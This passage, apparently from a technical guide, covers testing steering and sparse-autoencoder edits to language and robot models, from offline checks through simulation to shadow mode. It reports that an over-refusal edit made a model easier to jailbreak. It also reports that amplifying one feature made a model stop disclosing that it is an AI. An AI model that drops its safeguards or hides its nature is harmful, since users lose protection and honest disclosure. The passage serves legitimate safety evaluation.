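Even an edit that works on most inputs can damage related behavior. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods on four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They designed some edits to reduce over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They designed others to make a model follow a supplied text when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

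They built each edit from 256 examples and used another 100 to choose settings such as its strength. Then they measured the target behaviour, general abilities, a closely related behaviour that should stay the same, and that related behaviour on changed inputs. For over-refusal, the related behaviour was refusing harmful requests, and the changed inputs added "jailbreak" text designed to defeat refusals. For the second job, the related behaviour was answering correctly from memory, and the changed inputs included a true but irrelevant fact. For instance, a question about the 1994 college basketball champion came with a sentence about the 1996 champion.

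The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B, steered with an average-difference vector like the one above. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| What the test measured | Reducing over-refusal | Following the supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.80 |
| General knowledge | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| Related behaviour, ordinary inputs | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.40 |
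| Related behaviour, changed inputs | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.04 |

A tester who stopped after the third row would have approved both edits. Across all 20 combinations of model and method, resistance to jailbreaks fell by 0.05 to 0.30, and accuracy with a distracting fact fell by 0.10 to 0.25.

Goyal and Daumé found that the first failure occurs because adding jailbreak text to a harmful request moves its activations close to those of harmless requests, where the edit makes the model more willing to comply. Including refused harmful requests among the training examples did not fix this, and neither did removing the part of the steering vector that overlaps with genuine refusal.

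For a robot, the distracting fact is probably a closer parallel than the jailbreak. Few people will try to jailbreak a kitchen arm, but many will leave a second mug beside the one it should pick up. An edit that passes tests on a clear table could make the arm more likely to reach for the wrong object on a cluttered one.

### When a label does not name the cause

Researchers usually name an SAE feature after the inputs on which it is most active. That label can describe the feature's normal activity correctly and still fail to predict what happens when the feature is strengthened. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature in a small Qwen model that was most active where the model pointed out that it was an AI. Before steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a strength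 of 500, the model tended to drop the disclaimer and adopt the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, no answer contained a disclaimer.

Robot models show the same gap between a feature's activity and its effect. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) removed features from $\pi_{0.5}$ that were especially active in tasks involving a particular concept, and the success rate stayed at 93%. It fell by 14 percentage points when they instead removed features whose activity tracked the motor output.

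An unlabeled feature may also turn out to be useful. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features that change how high a simulated arm lifts a bowl. Multiplying the activity of one feature by 1.5 raised the bowl an extra 7.2 cm. On a different task, doing the same to a feature picked at random as a control raised the bowl an extra 6.1 cm. The arm completed the task every time.

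Researchers disagree about how well SAE steering can work with better labels. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that scores whether a steered language model works a chosen concept into its text, SAEs did worse than simple alternatives, including plain prompting. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that poor labels explained much of this gap. They matched features to users' topic tags on forum posts and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's LoRA baseline, though it still did worse than prompting.

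The reply makes a good case that careful selection matters, but it does not answer the concern about changed inputs, because AxBench rates only fluency, instruction following and use of the concept, and has no test like the distracting fact. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

### Good reconstructions that stop a robot working

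Some methods of feature clamping replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. The usual measure of a reconstruction $\hat h$ is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A value of 1 means a perfect copy. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs on the action expert of $\pi_{0.5}$ that scored above 0.95. When they wrote the reconstruction back into the model without editing any feature, success on simulated tasks fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

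The cause was that these SAEs averaged the 50 tokens the action expert processes at once, one for each movement in the batch. They then reconstructed the average and copied the result to all 50 positions. If two tokens have the values 1 and 3, even a perfect reconstruction of their average returns 2 for both. This erases the differences between tokens that distinguish approaching an object from grasping it. SAEs that handled each token separately kept the success rate at 81.3%.

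The success rates below show that averaging did not hurt every model. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of tokens. The other three added models are VLAs of different designs.

| Model | No SAE | Separate reconstruction for each token | One averaged reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
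| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action network) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

For X-VLA, averaged reconstructions did much better than separate ones, so a setting that is safe on one model can be harmful on another. Success also depends on how many features may be active at once. In tests of two layers of $\pi_{0.5}$ with separate reconstructions, the success rate was about 45% with 32 active features and 85% with 128, about the same as without an SAE.

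The original OpenVLA is even more fragile. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs that captured between 91% and 99.9% of the variance in its activations. Replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions cut success from 68% to almost nothing at three of the four layers they tested, and to 35% at the other. The SAE with the best reconstruction score left success at 0%. OpenVLA chooses each movement value from a set of bins, so a small error can put a value in the wrong bin. Most failed runs ended with the arm almost motionless. Once it stopped, the camera image stopped changing, so nothing prompted a different movement.

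On $\pi_{0.5}$, the same researchers found that success stayed above 95% at every layer they tested, higher than the 81.3% that Grant and colleagues report. The two groups trained their SAEs differently and tested different sets of layers, so neither figure reliably predicts the result for another team's SAE.

A simple precaution is to add only the change the edit makes, as in the earlier formula $h' = h + (v - z)\,d$, so that whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in $h$. In single comparisons using averaged SAEs, switching to this kind of write-back raised success from 0% to 73% on OpenVLA-OFT and from 2% to 82% on GR00T. Grant and colleagues report no such result for $\pi_{0.5}$.

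Some models produce movements by refining random numbers, so two runs on the same picture differ even without an edit. Grant and colleagues copied activations from one run of $\pi_{0.5}$ into another. With the same starting numbers, the second run reproduced the first run's movement exactly. With fresh starting numbers, the error was two to four times the size of the movement. This case is extreme because the copying overwrote the activations that would normally correct for the starting numbers. Still, an offline comparison should use the same starting numbers for the edited and unedited models, because otherwise chance differences will look like effects of the edit.

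### What happens when a feature is removed

Removing a feature, by setting its activation to zero, is a common way to find out what it does. Grant and colleagues did this for about 15,000 combinations of concept and task across five models. The share of removals that had no effect on success was 28% in SmolVLA, 54% in $\pi_{0.5}$, 59% in GR00T, 82% in X-VLA and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT.

Editing a single feature is often harmful in some models. In most layers of the action networks of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T, at least 40% of removals lowered success by 50 percentage points or more. At almost every layer of the other three models, fewer than 10% of removals lowered success that much. For $\pi_{0.5}$, removals typically either have no effect or disable the robot, so their average effect represents neither outcome.

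The effect of removing a feature depends as much on the part of the network as on the model. When Jin and colleagues removed highly ranked features from the language-vision network of $\pi_{0.5}$, average success fell by less than 3 points. In the action expert, removing one highly ranked feature usually lowered success from 96% to nearly zero, while removing features picked at random lowered it by 1 to 23 points. Removing a highly ranked feature chosen for one task did nearly the same damage to other tasks.

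When removing a feature has no effect, other features may perform the same function. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in the small Qwen model that they could suppress one at a time without harming its recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, the model sometimes wrote grammatical sentences with placeholders in place of ingredients and tools. The joint edit was also a larger change, so they compared it with random changes of about the same overall size. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the joint edit and in 6 of 2,400 with the random ones. Edits that have each passed a test alone therefore still need to be tested together.

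The effect of an edit also depends on when it is applied. In GR00T, removing features only during the early part of a run lowered the success rate by about 30 points, as much as removing them throughout. Removing them only in the middle or only at the end lowered it by about 14. Offline tests should therefore use recorded frames from every phase of the task and give results for each phase.

### Side effects of model patches

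There is less evidence about patches than about steering. The two direct measurements on robot models were described earlier. The small fine-tunes mostly lowered success, and the DROID patch slowed an arm's recovery from a missed grasp, though the arm still completed ordinary tasks.

Some findings about steering also apply to weight patches, because a patch can store a fixed steering vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added fixed vectors at every token, so a patch that stored their three-feature edit would produce the same recipes with placeholders for ingredients.

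Before running the whole edited model, a tester can see where a rank-one weight edit will act by calculating each recorded frame's overlap with the input the edit was designed for. If an edit meant for the moment of grasping has an overlap of 0.6 while the arm is still approaching, the layer will receive 60% of the correction too early. If the overlap is negative, the layer will receive a correction in the opposite direction, much as steering has the reverse of its intended effect on an anti-steerable input.

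Fine-tuning allows no such calculation, but we can measure how much it changes the activations at each layer. Grant and colleagues fed the same images to OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which differ in how they were fine-tuned, and compared the average activations at each layer. The cosine similarity was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 but fell to between 0.92 and 0.94 by the last layer. The difference in fine-tuning was much bigger than a typical patch, but the result suggests checking the late layers first. A steering vector or an SAE built on the old weights may no longer fit those layers in a patched model, so a robot that uses both kinds of edit needs its steering retested after every patch.

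### Checks to pass before anything moves

If the edit uses an SAE, the tester should first write the SAE's reconstruction back into the model without changing any features, then compare the predicted movements, rather than the activations, with those of the unmodified model. This should expose both the averaging fault in $\pi_{0.5}$ and the wrong bins in OpenVLA, which $R^2$ does not reveal. Five further checks apply to every edit, and the tester should set the pass condition for each in advance.

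1. Measure the effect on each input. For every recorded frame, run the model at several strengths and fit the slope of the quantity the edit is meant to change, such as predicted lift. Report the share of frames with a negative slope and the largest movement in the wrong direction, because one error of 8 cm matters more than many of 1 mm. This would have caught the question sets in which almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

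2. Compare the edit with random directions of equal size. A large disturbance can stop a robot whatever it means: when Grant and colleagues overwrote activations in the action expert of $\pi_{0.5}$ with random ones of the same size, success fell from 95% to 30% on one group of tasks and from 92% to 0% on another. If random directions change the predicted lift as much as the chosen one does, the tester has no evidence that the chosen direction represents lift. For SAE edits, randomly chosen features make a good second comparison, as the bowl-lifting result shows. A patch needs random weight changes of equal size.

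3. Sweep the full range of strengths, including any that a feedback controller could reach and both signs if the software allows them. The disclaimer feature looked correctly labelled until someone turned it up. High strengths can also make a robot fail its task altogether, sometimes after only a small increase, so the steps should be small near the intended setting. For a patch, the tester can scale the change in weights from zero to its full size.

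4. Run the edit on tasks it should not affect. An edit for carrying mugs should leave the predicted movements for opening a drawer almost unchanged. This check could have shown that the features Jin and colleagues selected for one task were just as important to others. It should include recordings of recoveries from mistakes, which an ordinary success rate hardly reflects and which the DROID patch suppressed.

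5. Change the inputs. Add clutter, move the target, alter the lighting and reword the instruction, then repeat the other checks. This would have caught the edits that Goyal and Daumé found harmless on ordinary questions and damaging when a distracting fact was present. SAEs need the same treatment: one trained on X-VLA's activations in LIBERO had an $R^2$ of 0.99 there and 0.34 on a simulated robot of another type. The changed inputs should also include positions that only the edited robot would reach, such as an arm already holding a mug unusually high. Recordings of the unedited robot will not contain them, so someone has to stage or simulate those scenes.

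## Simulation tests and the gap to real hardware

Offline analysis shows what movement an edited model would make but does not carry it out. A simulator carries out the movement and feeds the result back to the model, so errors can compound as they would on a real robot. No real equipment is damaged, and every run can start from the same scene. However, it is hard to tell how much of a simulated result will hold on hardware.

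### What fixed steering does over a whole run

Babu and colleagues tested CTRL-STEER by running OpenVLA on four groups of LIBERO tasks, with ten tasks in each group and 20 runs of each task. The unedited model succeeded in 71.37% of runs. Holding the chosen neurons at a value of 20 cut average success to 27.37% when the aim was to raise the arm, and to 1.8% when the aim was to speed it up.

For height, average success stayed at about 71% with the neurons held at 5 or 10, then dropped suddenly at 20. A tester who stopped at 10 would have had no warning of the drop.

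The height edit was meant to raise the arm, but at a strength of 20 the arm's mean height fell in all four groups, and at strengths of 5 and 10 it never rose by more than 3%.

| Measure and task group | Unedited | Fixed at 20 | PID controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean height (m), Long | 0.832 | 0.723 | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| Mean height (m), Goal | 1.056 | 1.041 | 1.058 | 1.062 |
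| Mean height (m), Object | 0.212 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.211 |
| Mean height (m), Spatial | 1.068 | 1.058 | 1.068 | 1.072 |
| Mean speed (cm/s), Long | 11.3 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| Mean speed (cm/s), Goal | 14.0 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Mean speed (cm/s), Object | 14.2 | 10.2 | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| Mean speed (cm/s), Spatial | 17.5 | 11.9 | 17.6 | 17.6 |

In one of the long tasks, the robot had to put two groceries in a basket. Strong steering meant to raise the arm often kept the robot from grasping the first item, which lowered the arm's average height. An offline test on recorded pictures of the arm carrying an object would miss this, because those pictures come from runs in which the grasp worked.

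Simulated runs also reveal side effects that a success rate doesn't show, because it counts all failed runs the same, including those where the arm never moves. Babu and colleagues illustrate failed runs in which the speed edit made the arm knock over nearby objects and the height edit made it jerk upwards and drop its load.

### How far feedback control moved the arm

Success rates held up under feedback control, averaging 71% for height and 72.5% for speed with the PID controller, and 73.88% and 76.12% with the learned controller. Babu and colleagues conclude that CTRL-STEER maintains the desired behaviour while protecting task performance. Their LIBERO results support the claim about task performance much better than the claim about behaviour. Neither controller changed mean height or mean speed by as much as 4% in any group, and many of the changes were in the wrong direction. The target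 speed was 30 cm a second, but the highest mean speed under feedback control was 17.6 cm a second, compared with 17.5 for the unedited model on the same tasks.

Babu and colleagues point out that mean height is a poor measure because the arm has to come down to grasp things, so they add two others. The 95th percentile of height changed by less than 3% under feedback control. The "area above threshold" adds up the arm's height above a set level over the whole run. This area grows with the length of the run, so an arm that fails and hovers until time runs out can score well. This probably happened on X-VLA, where fixed steering raised the area from 162 to 627 although mean height and the 95th percentile both fell and success dropped from 59% to 25%.

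The best evidence for feedback control comes from simulated pick-and-place tasks based on BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot demonstrations. The PID controller raised mean speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm a second and the success rate from 40% to 46%. The learned controller raised them to 21.4 cm a second and 49%. Fixed steering reached 25.2 cm a second, but the success rate fell to 15%.

The same method can thus have a useful effect on one benchmark and almost none on another. An edit with almost no effect also does little harm, so its success rate looks just like that of a safe and effective edit. The simulation test should therefore require a minimum change in the target behaviour as well as set a maximum loss of success.

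Safety edits are especially easy to misjudge. An edit meant to prevent collisions can appear to work just because it freezes the robot's arm. Testers should therefore report collisions alongside the task success rate and the distance the arm travelled.

### When steering switches on

SteerAct's two gates are a different kind of safeguard because they hold back the edit itself. Zhou and colleagues tested what each gate contributes on eight simulated tasks from the VLABench benchmark, with 200 runs per task.

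| Setting | Mean success |
|---|---|
| No steering | 23.6% |
| Steering with neither gate | 22.4% |
| Steering only after 10 decisions | 24.6% |
| Steering only after 20 decisions | 24.9% |
| Failure gate only | 23.1% |
| Support gate only | 29.9% |
| Both gates | 36.1% |

The support gate checks whether the run so far gives enough evidence for a comparison. It mattered more than the failure gate, which checks whether the run looks like a past failure. Waiting for a fixed number of decisions could not replace either gate.

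Average success with ungated steering was only about one point below that of the unedited model, a difference well within chance, but some individual tasks changed much more. On a task with fruit, ungated steering cut success from 33% to 19%, a bigger fall than chance readily explains even with eight tasks to choose from. On a task with drinks, it raised success from 15% to 24%. A simulation report should therefore list results for every task, for the same reason that an offline report should list every input.

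### How to measure agreement with the real robot

To judge a simulator, researchers run several models both in it and on a real robot, then compare the two sets of success rates. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) sets out the usual measures. Let $S_i$ be the success rate of model $i$ in simulation and $R_i$ its success rate on the robot. The Pearson correlation is

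$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)(R_i - \bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when the two sets have no linear relation. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures the cost of putting models in the wrong order:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\text{simulator and robot order } i \text{ and } j \text{ differently}\big]$$

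This metric takes the worst ranking mistake involving each model, measured by the gap between the two swapped models' results on the real robot, and averages those gaps over all models. Swapping two models that differ by 30 points on the robot therefore counts much more than swapping two that differ by 1 point. The best possible value is 0.

The invented example below compares an unedited model and two edits on a robot and in two simulators.

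| | Real robot | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Edit 1 | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Edit 2 | 40% | 70% | 72% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.13 |

Simulator B ranks edit 2 above the unedited model, although edit 2 does 20 points worse on the robot. This is the largest ranking error for both edit 2 and the unedited model, and edit 1 has no ranking errors, so the MMRV is $(0.20 + 0.20 + 0)/3 = 0.13$.

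Simulator A scores perfectly on both measures because each of its figures is exactly 50% plus half the real figure. But it shows edit 2 causing a 10-point loss when the real loss is 20 points. If the pass condition allowed a loss of up to 15 points, edit 2 would pass in simulator A and then fail on the robot.

### How well current simulators do

The *Practical Recipe* study compared three simulators with a real arm, using five VLAs and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers varied the appearance and layout of the scenes, reworded the instructions, and introduced unfamiliar objects. They ran 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. REALM's results matched the real arm's most closely, with an average correlation of 0.785 and an MMRV of 0.030. VLA-Arena scored 0.725 and 0.060, and SIMPLER scored 0.402 and 0.128.

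Those averages hide large differences between kinds of change. With reworded instructions, VLA-Arena ranked the five models in the same order as the real-robot tests, but with changes in appearance, its ranking had no correlation with the real one. The simulators also differed in which changes did the most damage. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects were the worst, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena new layouts were by far the worst. A tester who wants to know how well an edit works with unfamiliar objects should therefore choose a simulator whose results have matched a real robot's on unfamiliar objects, whatever its overall score.

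Five models are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the measured correlation is 0.8, the usual approximation puts the true value between about −0.3 and 0.99.

Simulations seem to predict real results better when they copy the scene more closely. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated scenes automatically from a single video of each real one. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, its results had a mean correlation of 0.911 with real results and an MMRV of 0.018. On the same comparison, the correlation for PolaRiS, an earlier system, was more than 0.59 lower. Scoring each step of a task separately raised SimFoundry's correlation from 0.90 to 0.95, because one difficult step no longer hid how well policies did on later steps.

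SimFoundry's method is limited to tabletop-style scenes, and it uses a vision-language model to estimate properties such as mass and friction. These estimates may be good enough for comparing two policies that both move slowly, but they are less reliable for judging an edit that makes an arm faster, because the result then depends on how much an object weighs and how easily it slips.

Some teams first fine-tune the robot's model on a little simulator data so that it handles simulated images better. In the *Practical Recipe* study, this raised REALM's average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878 and halved its MMRV. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the models' sensitivity to different kinds of change matched reality less closely than without fine-tuning.

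This kind of fine-tuning also changes the model, so the simulated test would measure the edit in a model that the robot will never run. The tester should at least repeat the offline checks on the adapted model.

### Why a good ranking may not predict an edit's effect

The studies above rank whole models, which often differ widely in ability. Testing an edit usually means checking whether one model's success rate rises or falls by a few points. A simulator can easily separate a model that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time and still get a 5-point change wrong.

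In one experiment, the *Practical Recipe* study took a task in which the arm puts a banana in a box and replaced the banana with five other objects, such as a carrot and a hot dog. Success rates changed, but the five models stayed in the same order each time. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but someone testing an edit also needs accurate success rates, which a correct ranking does not guarantee.

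Zhou and colleagues tested four kinds of steering on $\pi_{0.5}$ in two simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin and DexJoCo, and on a real robot, so their results allow a comparison of actual edits in simulation and on hardware. Each simulated figure below comes from 1,800 runs, and each real one from 90.

| Method | RoboTwin | DexJoCo | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 69.0% | 62.3% | 31.1% |
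| COAST | 68.4% | 65.3% | 21.1% |
| SAE steering as in Swann and colleagues | 71.4% | 65.6% | 40.0% |
| SteerAct in the action expert | 70.9% | 66.6% | 33.3% |
| SteerAct in the language-vision network | 77.7% | 71.9% | 52.2% |

RoboTwin ranks all five in the same order as the real robot, so its MMRV is 0, and the correlation is 0.94. These results are excellent by the usual standards, but RoboTwin greatly underestimates COAST's loss, which is 0.6 points in the simulator and 10 points on the robot. DexJoCo does worse, with a correlation of 0.76 and an MMRV of 0.067, because COAST scores 3 points higher than the unedited model there.

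Before blaming the simulators, we should check whether the drop on hardware could be chance. The unedited model succeeded in 28 of 90 trials and COAST in 19. Pooled, that is 47 successes in 180 trials, or 26.1%, and the standard test gives

$$z = \frac{0.311 - 0.211}{\sqrt{0.261 \times 0.739 \times \frac{2}{90}}} = \frac{0.100}{0.0655} \approx 1.53$$

A difference at least this large would appear about 13% of the time if COAST had no effect, so the drop is not statistically significant. The 95% range for COAST's effect runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 3 on the robot, and from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 2 in RoboTwin. These ranges overlap, so the two results may not conflict.

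Most of the drop came from one task, pushing a cube, where successes fell from 6 of 30 to none. Taken alone, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2.4% of the time. But this was the most extreme result among three tasks, and allowing for that raises the probability to about 7%.

The tasks and robots also differ between the columns. Zhou and colleagues trained the model used in simulation on 500 demonstrations per task and the one used on hardware on 30, which may be why success is so much lower on hardware. An edit might well do more damage to a model that already fails often. Zhou and colleagues may also have tested a different variant of COAST from the one with which Miao and colleagues got large gains on a real arm.

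The comparison therefore cannot prove that RoboTwin mispredicted COAST. But a simulated effect near zero does not rule out a large loss on the robot, since 90 real trials of the same method were compatible with a loss of more than 20 points. Simulation may also understate a gain. SteerAct in the language-vision network gained 8.7 points in RoboTwin and 21.1 on the robot, and the gain on the robot is significant ($z = 2.9$).

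### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

A tester who can afford some real trials can use them to correct the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. They run the model in $n$ scenes both on the robot and in simulation, and in a much larger number $N$ of further scenes in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate of real performance is

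$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the real score in scene $i$, $f_i$ is the simulated score in the same scene, and $f'_j$ are the scores in the extra simulations. The first term is the average score in the extra simulations, and the second is the simulator's average error in the paired scenes. Suppose a model scores 55% on the robot and 65% in simulation across 60 paired scenes. The simulator overestimates the score by 10 points, so if 700 further simulations average 70%, the corrected estimate is 60%.

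The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, provided the paired scenes are a random sample of the same kinds of scene as the rest. Whether it saves any real trials depends on how much the errors vary. With a very large number of simulations, the variance of the estimate is close to

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n}$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the spreads of the real and simulated scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between them across scenes. Real trials alone give a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$. The simulator helps only if $\rho > \sigma_f / (2\sigma_Y)$, which is 0.5 when the two spreads are equal. Below that point, simply ignoring the simulator gives a better answer than this formula does, however many simulations the tester runs.

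Badithela and colleagues tried a slightly more efficient version on a real arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired trials, the simulations narrowed the uncertainty as much as extra real trials would have, which reduced the hardware work by more than 25%. For $\pi_0$, fine-tuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was more than 20%.

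The tests of $\pi_0$ had used four starting positions for the object, one of which was hard both on the robot and in simulation. In the third case, the researchers left that position out but kept the same model, arm and simulator. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and the extra simulations gave no benefit. Most of the earlier agreement had probably come from the simulator reproducing the difference between the one hard position and the three easy ones.

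This matters for edits because a hard position is usually hard with or without the edit. Suppose an unedited model succeeds 90% of the time from an easy position and 30% from a hard one, both on the robot and in simulation. An edit then lowers both success rates by 10 points on the robot but doesn't change them in simulation. The simulated scores still correlate perfectly with the real ones across positions, but they don't show the 10-point drop caused by the edit.

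To solve this, the tester applies the correction to the change in score. In each paired scene, the tester runs the edited and unedited models on the robot and in simulation, four runs in all, and replaces every score in the formula with the edited score minus the unedited one. If the edit lowers the score by an average of 10 points on the robot, 1 point in the matching simulations, and 2 points in a thousand further simulations, the corrected estimate is a loss of $2 + (10 - 1) = 11$ points. The relevant correlation is then between real and simulated changes. Badithela and colleagues tested whole policies, so their figures of 0.59 and 0.72 may not apply to these changes.

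Two of their precautions are worth copying. They used the same random seed on the robot and in simulation. An offline comparison should likewise use the same seed for the edited and unedited models. They also averaged 20 simulated runs from starting points within a 2 cm square, instead of using a single run each time, because an object is never in exactly the same place twice.

The correction requires real trials of the edited model, so it cannot help anyone decide whether the first real trial is safe. It becomes useful in the constrained workspace, where each physical trial can also improve what the tester learns from the many simulated trials that follow.

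### Learned world models as simulators

In a conventional simulator, someone has to specify shapes, masses and friction for every new scene. A world model is a neural network that avoids this work by learning to predict the next camera image from recent images and the robot's movements. The robot's model can then run in closed loop on the predicted images.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, make a good case for testing robot policies in a learned world model. For each task, they recorded about 600 short episodes on a real two-armed robot, which took one person around six hours. The resulting model generates 15 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card and stays stable for more than ten minutes. It can handle rope and piles of small pieces, which are hard to model by hand. The researchers compared four types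 of policy, at several points in their training, on four tasks. Scores in the world model and on the robot had a strong positive correlation, though the world model's scores were slightly too high on three of the four tasks.

The 20 starting arrangements for each task came from the world model's own training distribution. An edit is meant to make the arm do something it would not otherwise do, so it is likely to take the arm outside that distribution. If no training recording shows a mug striking the roof of a microwave, the world model has little basis for predicting the result. It may show the mug passing through the roof or stopping gently, and either prediction would make the edit look safer than it is.

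*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that seven world models did poorly at reproducing the way policies fail. The researchers ran five policies on 20 RoboTwin tasks, in the conventional simulator and in each world model. The best world model had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator on success rates. On the stage of the task at which each policy failed, its correlation was 0.052, and no world model did better than 0.095. When the researchers ran the simulator a second time, the correlations between its two runs were 0.942 for success rates and 0.903 for failure stage, so chance explains very little of the gap.

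When effects are irreversible, the stage at which a robot fails can matter more than the failure itself. A missed grasp leaves a glass standing, while a failure during placement may drop it. In a task that involved arranging blocks by size, 66% of one policy's runs in the conventional simulator failed as the robot tried to grasp the small block, and 16% failed as it put a block down. In one world model, those rates were 6% and 46%.

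Zhang and colleagues also looked for pairs of nearly identical scenes where a policy's success rate differed sharply. The world models underestimated the difference in 95.2% of their comparisons. Turning one bottle a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. In four world models the success rate rose, in one it stayed the same, and in the other two it fell by only 20 points.

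These tests compared world models with a conventional simulator and changed the scene instead of the robot's model, so they are indirect evidence about edits on hardware. The direction of the error is still worrying because, if world models also understate the effects of edits, harmful edits will tend to look harmless.

The two studies can be reconciled because they tested world models differently. Wang and colleagues trained a model for each task and tested it on familiar arrangements, where it worked well enough to choose between policies. Zhang and colleagues required more detailed predictions, including what happens at the limits of a policy's abilities. For now, a world model is a reasonable way to discard weak edits early, but a pass in one should not count in favour of a physical trial unless someone has checked that the same world model reproduces the known effect of a similar edit.

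### Using simulation to look for damage

Most of the benchmarks above score only whether the robot finished its task, and a rigid simulated mug cannot crack. Testers therefore have to add measurements that stand in for damage, such as peak contact force, the load on each joint, the number of objects moved or dropped, and the smallest distance between any part of the robot and a simulated person.

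Simulation is also the only closed-loop stage where testers can deliberately look for the worst outcomes. They can put a simulated hand beside the mug, raise the edit to its maximum strength, and make the object heavier or more slippery than expected. Because the exact friction and camera delay are unknown, it makes sense to test the edit across a plausible range of values and judge it by the worst result. Each run needs a matching run without the edit, using the same scene and random seed, so that the tester can tell whether the edit or the task itself caused the danger.

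A bad result in simulation deserves more weight than a good one. If the edited arm hits the simulated hand and the unedited arm does not, testers should rework the edit even if the simulator is crude, because a false alarm wastes only computing time. If the edited arm never touches the hand, that result covers only the scenes and physical values in the simulator, and the real kitchen may contain others.

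## Running the edited model in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the edited model receives live images while another controller moves the arm, so testers learn how the model responds to real cameras, lighting and clutter. Because the model's commands do not move the arm, testers cannot learn how it would respond to the results of its own actions.

### Setting up the comparison

The unedited model usually drives, and the procedure has five steps.

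1. Load two copies of the model, apply the edit to one, and connect only the other to the motors. Give the edited copy its own processor so that it cannot slow down the copy that drives.
2. At every decision, send both copies the same images, joint angles and instruction. If the model starts from random numbers, give both copies the same ones.
3. Log the inputs, both proposed batches of movements, the time each copy took, and the edit's internal record, such as the steering strength α.
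4. Work out where each batch would take the gripper, and measure how far apart the two paths get.
5. Sort the disagreements by size and by the harm that the edited path could do.

If $p_{t,k}$ is the planned position of the gripper after $k$ movements of the batch from decision $t$, the size of a disagreement is

$$d_t = \max_{1 \le k \le K} \big\lVert p^{\text{edited}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{unedited}}_{t,k} \big\rVert$$

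Here $K$ is the number of movements the robot carries out before it takes a new observation, which was 16 on the slower $\pi_0$ arms. $d_t$ leaves out later movements in the batch because the robot would have replaced them before carrying them out. A third copy of the model, unedited but given different random starting numbers, shows how large $d_t$ gets by chance.

Size is a poor guide to harm, as these invented cases show on the four-level scale from earlier:

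| Edited path compared with the unedited one | What is in the way | Harm level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm higher | Nothing | None | Count it as the intended effect |
| 3 cm lower | A plastic cup | 1 | Review a sample of such cases |
| 2 cm to the left | A full glass beaker | 2 | Review every case |
| 1 cm further forward | A person's hand | 4 | Stop and rework the edit |

The code outline for shadow validation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a similar structure. Its inputs are the new policy, the controller in charge, the live data and a safety model, and it switches off randomness in the new policy's choices.

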